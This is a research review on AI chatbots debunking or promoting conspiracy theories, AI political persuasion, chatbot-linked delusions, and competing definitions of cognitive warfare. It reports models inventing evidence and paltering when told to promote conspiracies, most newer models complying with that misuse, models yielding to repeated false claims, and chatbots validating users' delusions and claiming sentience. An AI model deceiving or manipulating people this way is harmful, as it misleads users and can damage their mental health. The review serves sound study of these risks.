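Many psychologists think that conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as the need to feel in control, and that facts therefore have little effect on believers. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the facts were too general. Two people who both think the American government staged the 11 September attacks may rely on different evidence, so a leaflet that addresses one person's reasons may miss the other's. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to each person's own reasons.

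Their procedure, which most later studies copied, had five steps:

1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a model made by OpenAI, condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis left out people who gave a rating below 50.
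3. A computer randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with the model. The others talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better.
4. The model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, along with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversation lasted three rounds, or 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI.
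5. Participants rated the same sentence again, and in the first experiment they did so once more after ten days and after two months.

In the first experiment, belief fell by about 21% among people who discussed their theory and 1% among those who discussed something else, a difference of 16.8 points on the belief scale. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. About 27% of those who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. Nearly three quarters of those who discussed their theory still leaned towards it, though usually with less confidence.

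Two months later, belief had not risen again. Participants' belief in 15 other popular conspiracy theories, which the chatbot had not discussed, also fell by about three points on average. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The model did not talk people out of theories that were plainly true, such as the one about MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. But only 1.2% of participants, or about 26 people, named such a theory, so this is weak evidence that the method lowers belief only in false theories.

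In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it, a formal warning to readers. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper and its computer code had applied different rules for excluding participants, and an error in merging the data had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results in the same direction and of similar size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who led one of the Facebook experiments, told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the main result in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

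In September 2026, the researchers posted corrected files. *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) now gives 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that persisted after two months. The figures in points above come from the original version. The errors seem to have been careless but not serious enough to invalidate the findings. Nyhan's replications matter more than usual because much of the other research in this area comes from teams that overlap with the original one.

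### Theories about events still unfolding

GPT-4 Turbo could draw on plenty of rebuttals from decades of writing about the Kennedy assassination or the moon landings, but there may be almost none in the first days after a shocking event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) therefore ran two experiments shortly after attacks on American political figures, reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

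The first experiment took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024. The gunman left no manifesto, and the public knew almost nothing about his motives. Within a week, half of a nationally representative sample of Americans had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it. The second experiment took place 6 to 8 days after the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025, when the public knew somewhat more about the killer.

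Participants described what they thought had happened. The main analyses covered the 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second whose accounts contained conspiratorial ideas. Half of the participants were assigned to talk for at least five rounds with one of Google's Gemini models, which was instructed to change their minds. A quarter argued with the same model about cats and dogs, and a quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the attack. Comparing the first group with those who read the list separates the effect of conversation from the effect of learning the facts.

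The table shows how many points lower the first group scored afterwards on three measures of belief, each running from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Trump: compared with unrelated chat | Trump: compared with fact list | Kirk: compared with unrelated chat | Kirk: compared with fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own theory | 7.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| "There is a cover-up or conspiracy" | 7.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
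| Hidden factors lie behind the attack | 7.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 6.2 |

All of these differences are statistically reliable except the 3.2, which falls just short. They are about half the size of those in the 2024 paper. Because the model had fewer facts about the Trump shooting, it relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more on urging patience, asking what would count as proof and recommending reliable sources. It didn't increase trust in the official account of that shooting, perhaps because an official account barely existed. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly insisted that Kirk had not been murdered.

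In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking conversation early, compared with three who left the conversation about pets and none who abandoned the list. The researchers counted the beliefs of everyone who left as unchanged, which keeps the estimate cautious. The dropouts suggest that some people don't want to be argued with, even when they are paid for it.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking to a chatbot about one conspiracy theory made people warier of the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a second gunman hiding near him. People who had debated the first attempt with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a shooting and fire at a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan and found no such difference. They had preregistered the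 second experiment, publicly fixing their analysis in advance, but not the first. Costello and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

### Talking people into a theory

The same method can also promote conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false. The researchers chose undecided people so that both kinds of conversation would start near the middle of the belief scale.

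In the first experiment, the team used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o after removing almost all of its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, but the difference in size between the two effects was too small to be reliable. Debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion more often persuaded people that there might be some truth in the theory.

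Participants rated the chatbot that promoted their theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that challenged it, and rated its arguments as stronger. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one. People therefore can't rely on how helpful a conversation seemed to judge whether it was honest.

One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the model rebutted its own false claims. Few people's confidence changed this much, but on average the corrections left belief about six points below its original level in the first experiment and about three points below it in the second.

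These corrections came immediately after the deception, from the same kind of source, and in conversations set up for that purpose. In ordinary life, a person might hold the belief for months, tell friends about it and never see a correction. The researchers could hardly have tested this without leaving people misled, so nobody knows how long a belief planted by a chatbot would last.

### What the safeguards did

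The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, but the safeguards made almost no difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, and belief rose by 11.9 points.

In the third experiment, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model debunked theories about as effectively as before, but when it promoted them, it raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of conversations it failed to argue for the theory at all, often because it began to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against it. In the conversations promoting a theory, the share of claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%.

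Belief still rose, because a model can mislead people with true statements. Psychologists call this paltering. Suppose a chatbot is arguing to the shopkeeper that the mayor's party cut the town's power. It could tell him that the lights went out shortly before the rally, that the inspector once worked for the council and that the report took a week to appear. A fact-checker might find nothing to correct in any of these statements, but none of them shows that there was a plot. Conspiracy authors have long used the same method when they collect unexplained details.

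The fourth experiment compared newer models from four companies. They had their normal safeguards, but the instructions gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims when told to promote it | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
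| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it, so people became less convinced. The other three models complied. When instructed to argue against the theory, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but in early 2026 most companies had not done so.

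The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. Debunking clearly had the stronger effect on sharing. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking, while promotion by Claude or Grok raised it by less than nine points, and neither increase was quite reliable. The posts were hypothetical because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories online. People may need more confidence to tell others about a plot than to suspect one privately.

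### How models handle conspiratorial text

In real use, people are more likely to bring a conspiracy theory to the model than the model is to introduce one. For *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) collected short passages from online conspiracy articles and asked two trained annotators to mark which of six traits each passage showed. The traits included an assumption of evil motives, extreme distrust of official accounts, and immunity to evidence, which is close to what this report calls self-sealing belief. Acceptance of contradictory theories, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her death, was one of the rarest traits. This fits van Prooijen's argument that few people really hold both beliefs.

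The team then asked six models to rewrite passages to sound like journalism. Some passages were conspiratorial, and others were ordinary false claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The models went along with the conspiratorial passages more often. GPT-4o tended to push back when a passage openly alleged evil motives or dismissed counterevidence, but reproduced subtler forms of suspicion much more readily. The models could identify conspiratorial traits fairly well when asked to, yet a user who asked for a rewrite of a suspicious draft could get back a more respectable version of it.

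Users can also weaken a model's resistance to a false claim by repeating it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept repeating a false statement to seven models. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the statement, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. If replies were independent, a user looking for confirmation who repeated a falsehood 20 times would have about a 2% chance of getting at least one affirming reply from the model with the lowest rate and a 93% chance from the model with the highest.

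### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Costello and his colleagues had expected the chatbot's ability to tailor its replies to be crucial. Later variations on the 2024 experiment suggest that the content of the conversation matters more than who delivers it. *Just the facts* tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In a review of this work, Costello and colleagues identify relevant facts and evidence as the key factor. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found the effect even among people who thought they were talking to a human. Being seen as an AI may slightly weaken the effect, since the full title of *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* adds "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI".

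The largest study of the subject, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), concerns politics. It randomly assigned 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, or to a comparison group that had no such conversation. The average persuasion effect was 9.4 percentage points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a 200-word message written by a model. About 40% of the effect remained a month later, much less than in the experiments on conspiracy theories. This may be because people keep hearing new arguments about political issues but seldom about theories they have given up.

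Hackenburg's team estimated how much computing power developers had used to train each model, and found that a tenfold increase was associated with a persuasion effect about 1.6 points larger. That is a modest gain for such an expensive increase.

**Training for persuasion.** After a model's initial training on a mass of text, developers train it further to behave in particular ways. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different further training differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. The chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and the program picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to about 9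 points, matching the much larger GPT-4o. A small group with limited money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a major company or its safeguards.

**Personalisation.** Telling the models about participants' views, reasons and demographics added only 0.4 points on average, and always less than one point, although many people fear that AI will use personal data to find each individual's weak spot. This is consistent with the idea that a chatbot should answer a person's own reasons, because even a model with no personal data can read what the person types.

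The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to reframe the issue in terms of the person's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between versions of the experiment.

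The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, though 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. When told to use information, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. A participant would have seen roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims when the model was told to use information, and about two otherwise. When the researchers combined the most persuasive methods, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of the claims inaccurate.

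The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which requiring accuracy cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two thirds. The results probably differ because of the subject. Someone arguing for or against a rise in the minimum wage has plenty of facts to use, but someone arguing that aircraft spray mind-control chemicals has very few. Having to tell the truth therefore puts the advocate of a false theory at a disadvantage, and most of that disadvantage disappears if the advocate can lie.

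Most of these results come from older models. The 2024 experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, and Hackenburg's strongest models were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are well behind the best models of December 2026. Greater size alone would make the newer models only somewhat more persuasive, but training matters more than size, and companies change it with every release. The newer models' safeguards may also be better or worse than those in the tables above, and anyone who runs their own copy of a model can remove them.

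It's also unclear how often people would stay in such conversations voluntarily. Hackenburg's participants were paid to take part. They stayed for seven rounds on average when only two were required, which suggests that they were interested, but people who sign up for surveys about politics are not typical.

### The chatbot as a source of hidden truth

All these experiments lasted minutes, and the researchers decided what the model should argue. Some people spend months talking to a chatbot that hasn't been assigned a position to argue, and a few come to believe that it is revealing something to them. Of the evidence on chatbots, these cases come closest to the JCRT editors' idea of continual revelation.

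Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, a paper by two researchers in psychosis and a computer scientist, offers an account of how it might happen. "Philosophical vertigo" is their name for a loosening of the standards that people normally use to decide what is real and what makes sense. It has three parts:

- People become unsure what kinds of things exist, for example whether a machine can have a mind.
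- They no longer agree on whom to trust or what counts as evidence.
- Everything starts to feel urgent and full of meaning, as though a great change were about to arrive.

The paper describes two routes to this state. The first is public talk about AI, which can unsettle even people who never use it. The second is private conversation, where a chatbot's reply works like testimony from another person, and the chatbot's warmth, memory and apparent personality may lead users to give that reply too much weight. Pollak and his co-authors worry less about any one false belief than about a slow change in how people form beliefs. They imagine society breaking up into countless pairs of one person and one chatbot, each with its own standards of truth. Each pair would lack Pyeong An Jang's "resistant other", the independent person who makes a believer think again, unless the chatbot took on that role.

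In the most severe cases, chatbots have agreed with and built on users' false beliefs, and sometimes suggested new ones, until the users developed delusions. Pollak and colleagues report that some of these people had no recorded history of severe mental illness, and that outcomes have included hospital treatment, suicide and killings. The delusions often have a spiritual side, such as the belief that the AI is conscious or all-knowing. Many concern the user's own special importance or relationship with the AI, so they are not usually conspiracy theories in this report's sense, though the paranoid ones come closer.

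Such case reports show that this can happen, but not how often, or whether the chatbot caused the illness. Some people develop delusions every year, and those who do so now are likely to have a chatbot on their phone, much as earlier patients found messages in radio and television broadcasts. However, the people in these cases often seem to be older than is typical for a first episode of psychosis. Pollak and colleagues treat the cases as the visible extreme of a milder shift across the whole population, but this is a hypothesis, and their paper contains no measurements to support it.

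In 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained nearly 400,000 messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of theirs. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, this figure describes bad cases rather than most users' experience.

Two other studies give a rough idea of how common such problems are. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users the company then reported. Many of them may have been ill already, and software that looks for something so rare will flag some healthy people by mistake. In 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that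 the chatbot might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed serious potential for this, though in some of the examples the chatbot had confirmed users' stories of persecution. Users tended to rate the more worrying conversations more highly, much as Costello's participants preferred the chatbot that promoted their theory.

Even a small percentage of chatbot users can be a lot of people. But neither study counted the users who treat a chatbot as an oracle, and they would not necessarily seem ill. Aliona Ikonnikova hand-picked Zhihu posts about AI as something sacred, so they can't be used to estimate that number, and some of their writers may have been joking or exaggerating.

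Across the four studies of promotion and debunking, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model pushed them, while those who used it frequently moved less. Frequent use may teach people that chatbots make mistakes, which would make them less likely to treat a chatbot's answers as authoritative. However, the researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI more often, so the frequent users may have been harder to persuade to begin with.

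### How sealed are these beliefs?

After eight minutes of argument and relevant facts, most participants lowered their ratings of their conspiracy beliefs, and the lower ratings lasted. A believer whose theory was fully self-sealing would have concluded that OpenAI was part of the plot, but most participants apparently did not. Many of these beliefs therefore pass, at least in part, Dirk Netter's test of whether believers can revise their views.

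The results also make Jang's version of the analogy less likely. If a conspiracy theory satisfied a need that religion used to meet, people who lost confidence in the theory should soon have returned to it or found another. In the 2024 experiments, belief stayed lower for two months, and belief in other theories fell as well. In the 2026 experiments on promotion and debunking, religiosity had no reliable relationship with how much a participant's belief changed.

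Those who defend the analogy can reply that the experiments reached the wrong people. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their participants were Americans who take online surveys for money, so the results might not apply to people active in conspiracy groups. They also thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. People who think technology companies are part of the conspiracy have a good reason to avoid one.

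If commitment means certainty, the most committed people may change their minds at least as much as anyone else. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and the strongest deniers changed their minds the most. In the Kirk experiment, debunking worked somewhat better on people who had been surer of their theory, although in the Trump experiment certainty made no difference. People whose certainty starts near 100 also have more room to lower it.

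The results are less encouraging if commitment means how much a theory matters to a person's life. In the 2024 study, the effect shrank as participants rated their theory more important to their view of the world. Among those who gave it the highest rating, belief fell by only 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 11. A man can be 95% certain that the mayor cut the power and rarely think about it, while a QAnon follower who is no more certain may have made most of her friends through the movement and would lose a great deal by leaving. The analogy with faith is more plausible for people like her, but surveys contain many more people like him.

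Researchers also lack a comparison with religion itself. To find out whether conspiracy beliefs are more or less open to evidence than religious ones, they would need to hold the same three-round conversation about a miracle, a prophecy or the truth of a scripture, and measure belief in the same way. If religious belief also moved by 12 points, the two would look similarly open to evidence, and both more open than the analogy assumes.

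## How is cognitive warfare defined?

The JCRT editors' third claim concerns people who deliberately exploit suspicion to defeat an enemy, which was not the purpose of the feeds and chatbots in these experiments. Military writers increasingly call this cognitive warfare, but they disagree about what the term covers. NATO's definition may include a health ministry that corrects a false rumour, while another definition may exclude the foreign agents who started it. As a result, people who argue about how well cognitive warfare works are often counting different things.

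The JCRT conference call doesn't settle the definition of cognitive warfare. It connects the term with "state and platform attempts to govern perception, attention, and trust", which would include a video site designed only to keep people watching.

### Reflexive control

Soviet researchers developed one of the main ideas behind the term "cognitive warfare" in the 1960s. Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist, studied conflicts in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning. A general who understands how his enemy sees the battlefield and makes decisions can use that knowledge to influence those decisions. Soviet theorists called this reflexive control. Timothy Thomas, an American analyst of the Russian military, described it in 2004 as giving an opponent specially prepared information so that he voluntarily makes a decision the sender has chosen in advance.

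Suppose a general wants to cross a river by its southern bridge, where the enemy has most of his tanks:

1. The general learns that the enemy commander trusts intercepted radio traffic more than he trusts his scouts.
2. He sends a few trucks north, and their crews imitate the radio traffic of an armoured division.
3. The enemy commander picks up the signals, works out that the attack will come in the north, and moves his tanks there.
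4. The general crosses in the south.

The enemy commander reasoned well from what he knew, and nobody forced him to do anything. The general didn't need to change the commander's loyalties or his opinion of the war. The general might not have needed to lie, because if he had a real division training in the north, he could have let the enemy find it.

In the abstract for his JCRT keynote, Storm puts reflexive control alongside cybernetics, propaganda studies and psychic research, which he thinks converged in the Cold War military and the industries around it. He also draws on the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler's idea that civilian media are basically military technology that has settled into everyday life. On this account, modern systems of influence still rely on feedback loops that capture attention and bypass deliberation, and Storm asks how people might demilitarise the mind.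 Feeds partly resemble reflexive control, since a feed's software also predicts how somebody will react and chooses what to show him, much as the general chose his radio signals. But the general wanted one particular decision from one opponent, whereas the company running a feed mostly wants its users to keep scrolling.

### China's "three warfares"

In 2003 China's Communist Party and its Central Military Commission approved a doctrine called the "three warfares". Public opinion warfare tries to shape news coverage at home and abroad. Psychological warfare tries to weaken the resolve of enemy troops and leaders. Legal warfare uses treaties, statutes and court cases to make China's actions look lawful and its opponents' look unlawful. All three can take place in peacetime.

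The doctrine sorts activities by tool. Chinese military writers later began to sort them by target as well, and wrote of operations in the "cognitive domain", treating perception and judgement as a space to fight in, like the sea. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) credits China's People's Liberation Army with introducing the term cognitive warfare more than a decade ago. It adds that there is still no common understanding of the term or agreement that a cognitive domain exists.

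The Pentagon describes China's aim as manipulating information to attack an adversary's ability to make decisions, according to a 2025 Washington Times story that the blog Station HYPO reprinted. The same story covers Chinese plans for deepfake videos that would confuse foreign commanders, and for "neurocognitive warfare", which would use neuroscience and psychology against an enemy. The Pentagon says China is "exploring" such capabilities, which doesn't show that it has working weapons of this kind.

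### How NATO's wording changed

In 2020 the Innovation Hub at Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that plans the alliance's future forces, began to study cognitive warfare. François du Cluzel, a former French officer who worked there, wrote its best-known paper, which describes cognitive warfare as "manipulation of the enemy's cognition", meant to weaken, influence, delay or even destroy the enemy. The hub also suggested that NATO add a "human domain" to the five in which it already plans to fight, which are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

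Storm's abstract mentions a NATO statement declaring the mind the "sixth domain" of warfare, but the alliance has not adopted the idea. *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from the office of NATO's Chief Scientist, describes cognition as a dimension that cuts across the existing domains.

A team of NATO scientists reported in 2023 that the goal of cognitive warfare was "exploiting facets of cognition to disrupt, undermine, influence, or modify human decision-making". NATO Allied Command Transformation's exploratory concept, a first draft of a shared doctrine also from 2023, described offensive manoeuvres that directly target the human mind. In 2024 the command still described cognitive warfare as something enemies do, warning in *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* of adversaries who fight "with lies and manipulation" and try to undermine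 public trust in the alliance.

The Cognitive Warfare Concept that NATO approved in 2025 drops that one-sidedness. It defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority", consisting of "deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities", in peace as well as in war, "designed to gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage". The word "protect" extends the definition to defence, and "non-military" extends it to ministries, schools and broadcasters. A ministry's answer to a rumour can therefore be as much a part of cognitive warfare as the rumour itself.

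Tanna Krewson, who led the work on the concept, insists in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (2025) that cognitive warfare "is the fight itself", not a means of fighting. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay defending the concept, compares propaganda and deception to torpedoes. A torpedo is a tool that navies use in submarine warfare, not submarine warfare as a whole, and propaganda and deception are tools of cognitive warfare in the same sense.

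The essay *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do* disputes this. It points out that the exploratory concept had described activities, and argues that the phrase about superiority names an objective. The distinction matters because if cognitive warfare is something people do, investigators can accuse a government of it and lawyers can try to forbid it. If it is a contest for superiority, every government with an opponent is already in it, including those that only defend themselves.

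The definition is also nearly circular, since it defines cognitive warfare in terms of cognitive superiority. In 2021, NATO had defined cognitive superiority as understanding the environment, potential adversaries and the alliance's own capabilities well enough to anticipate and decide faster. An alliance could achieve that with better intelligence and staff training, so the 2025 wording, taken literally, covers activities that don't involve influencing anyone's mind.

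The Chief Scientist's report doesn't fully resolve whether NATO's work on cognitive warfare is only defensive. Its research teams took a purely defensive approach, but its foreword calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare". The report carries a notice that it is not NATO's official position. Fourteen of the 20 research projects it describes are classified, so outsiders can't check how those teams used the term.

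NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, the CCDCOE, published a paper in 2026 on the foundations of collective judgement. Its subject is a society's capacity to judge things together, a much larger target than Lefebvre's single commander. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* notes that one of the paper's authors works at the centre and two have Ukrainian affiliations, and advises readers to remember that experience of Russian operations informs the theory.

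### The definition that Congress wanted

In July 2025 the US Senate Armed Services Committee complained that officials kept confusing information warfare, information operations, cyberwarfare, cognitive warfare and influence operations. It told the Secretary of Defense to send Congress a report by 31 March 2026. The report had to define cognitive warfare, relate it to existing doctrine and identify the organisations responsible for it. It also had to assess the value of "narrative intelligence", or intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build.

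The instruction to the US defence department to define cognitive warfare probably comes from a Senate committee report, and not, as many writers say, from the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law on defence policy. Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), which proposes a definition, cites a passage in Senate Report 119-39, the committee's commentary on its own bill. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) dates that report to 15 July 2025, months before the law was final. Such commentary isn't law, although departments seldom ignore the committees that authorise their spending.

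Three former officers, Charles Cleveland, Daniel Brookes and David Maxwell, had urged the Pentagon to build on NATO's work. They wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* that the Chief Scientist's report offered a way to distinguish the terms that Congress thought officials were confusing. The deadline passed, and by September 2026 the department had published no definition, according to Robert Green, an independent researcher, in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026). The department may have sent Congress a report that it hasn't released.

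Other officials didn't wait. Three days after the deadline, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was starting a cognitive warfare project. Its chief technology officer for AI, Sam Gray, said the aim was to "disrupt the cognition and the thinking ability of an adversary or person". *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes how the Army merged two groups of specialists into one branch, a project it first called information warfare before returning to the old name, psychological operations. The new courses teach officers to influence an enemy commander's next move, whereas the old ones concentrated on messages to large populations.

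The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO En Bloc 1* includes a proposal to add "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare" to the legal list of special operations activities. If it becomes law without a published definition, American special forces will be legally responsible for something their department hasn't publicly explained. A September article from NDU Press (2026), the US National Defense University's publisher, found that the defensive side of cognitive warfare was still "doctrinally undefined". The article proposed defining it narrowly as protecting friendly forces from attempts to distort their perception and degrade their decisions.

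Green thinks that existing definitions describe the aim of cognitive warfare correctly but leave out the ability to tailor a message to each person, which separates it from older propaganda. He therefore defines it as a sustained contest, below the threshold of armed conflict, to shape a population's perceptions, judgements and decisions "through the profiling of personal data". By this definition, stealing data is part of cognitive warfare, and Green includes the Chinese breaches of the US government's personnel office, the insurer Anthem and the hotel chain Marriott.

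Green's definition is the easiest to apply, because investigators can often establish whether a campaign used personal data. But it assumes that personal details make a message much more persuasive. Hackenburg's study of AI persuasion suggests that they add very little, which makes them an odd basis for defining cognitive warfare.

### Boyd's cycle

The proposal in *Defining Cognitive Warfare* comes from a longer paper of March 2026, where Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, start from decisions. They use a model by John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and colonel, who thought that people in combat go round a cycle of four steps: they observe, orient themselves, decide and act. The side that gets through the cycle faster and more accurately tends to win. An attacker can interfere at each step:

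- **Observe:** he can flood the other side with reports, or fake them, so that it notices the wrong things.
- **Orient:** he can encourage a misleading interpretation by stirring up fear or loyalty to a group.
- **Decide:** he can make the other side hesitate, or make it overconfident.
- **Act:** he can provoke it into moving too soon, or into doing nothing.

Rushing and colleagues define cognitive warfare as "a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making". The adversaries try to gain an advantage by influencing or disrupting how people see a situation, make sense of it, judge it and respond to it. Some of these effects appear within minutes or days. Others build up over weeks or years, as people change their minds about whom to trust and are then easier to confuse when a later shock comes.

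Their example is an invented country, Norland, whose government is about to let allied forces use its ports and roads. After an ambiguous accident involving a supply convoy, a hostile state puts out a stream of misleading material for 72 hours. Allied and local officials have to decide whether to stop the convoys, impose curfews, publicly blame somebody or postpone the agreement. An analyst would check time-stamped command logs to see whether the officials took longer than usual to decide or reversed their decisions. The attacker gains the advantage by adapting faster and spending less, and can do so without anyone believing its story.

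The definition covers damage that the persuasion effect would miss. A rumour that convinces no one has a persuasion effect of zero, but it still does damage if it ties up a staff for two days. Conversely, Rushing and Xu write in Small Wars Journal that a psychological operation may change attitudes without making anyone's decisions worse.

The paper is less clear about when somebody has won. Rushing and colleagues first require a side to achieve its goals at will, faster than its opponent and with far fewer resources, a standard that hardly any real campaign could meet. Elsewhere they say a side has cognitive superiority as long as it keeps a relative advantage in decisions. Their definition also doesn't require a war. Two parties in a long election campaign, or rival lawyers in a six-month trial, adapt to each other and seek an advantage by shaping how people perceive and judge things. Only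 the word "adversaries" might exclude them, but lawyers also call themselves adversaries.

The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Definition | Who acts | Target | Means | Aim | In peacetime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive control, 1960s | One side in a conflict | The opponent's decision-makers | Prepared information, true or false | The opponent freely makes the decision chosen for him | Yes |
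| China's three warfares, 2003 | Party and armed forces | Publics, troops and governments | Media, psychological pressure, law | Weaken opponents and justify China's actions | Yes |
| Du Cluzel, about 2020 | Any adversary | "The enemy's cognition" | Manipulation | Weaken, influence, delay or destroy the enemy | Yes |
| NATO's exploratory concept, 2023 | An attacker | The human mind | Offensive manoeuvres | Influence beliefs, decisions and behaviour | Yes |
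| NATO's approved concept, 2025 | All sides | Left open | Coordinated military and non-military activities | "Gain, maintain and protect cognitive advantage" | Yes |
| Rushing and colleagues, 2026 | Attackers and defenders | Human decision-making, from one person to a population | Any | Relative advantage in decisions | Yes |
| Green, 2026 | Left open | A population | Profiling of personal data | Shape perceptions, judgements and decisions | Yes, and only below armed conflict |

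### One rumour, three definitions

A hypothetical case shows how far these definitions differ in practice. Suppose a foreign intelligence service pays a marketing firm to run 200 accounts that pose as local parents. For a week, the accounts spread a rumour that a new measles vaccine makes girls infertile, and everybody sees the same posts. The health ministry normally answers a safety scare within two days, but its officials argue about suspending the vaccine and take nine. A later survey finds that no more parents distrust the vaccine than before.

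The posts were deliberate and coordinated, and under NATO's approved concept it doesn't matter that the firm is civilian or that the countries are at peace. The harder question is what the foreign service was trying to achieve. If it wanted citizens to lose confidence in their ministry, it was seeking a cognitive advantage, and the case fits. If it wanted to help a state-owned drug company sell a rival vaccine, the posts look more like commercial fraud. Investigators would need the contract or emails to tell which it was.

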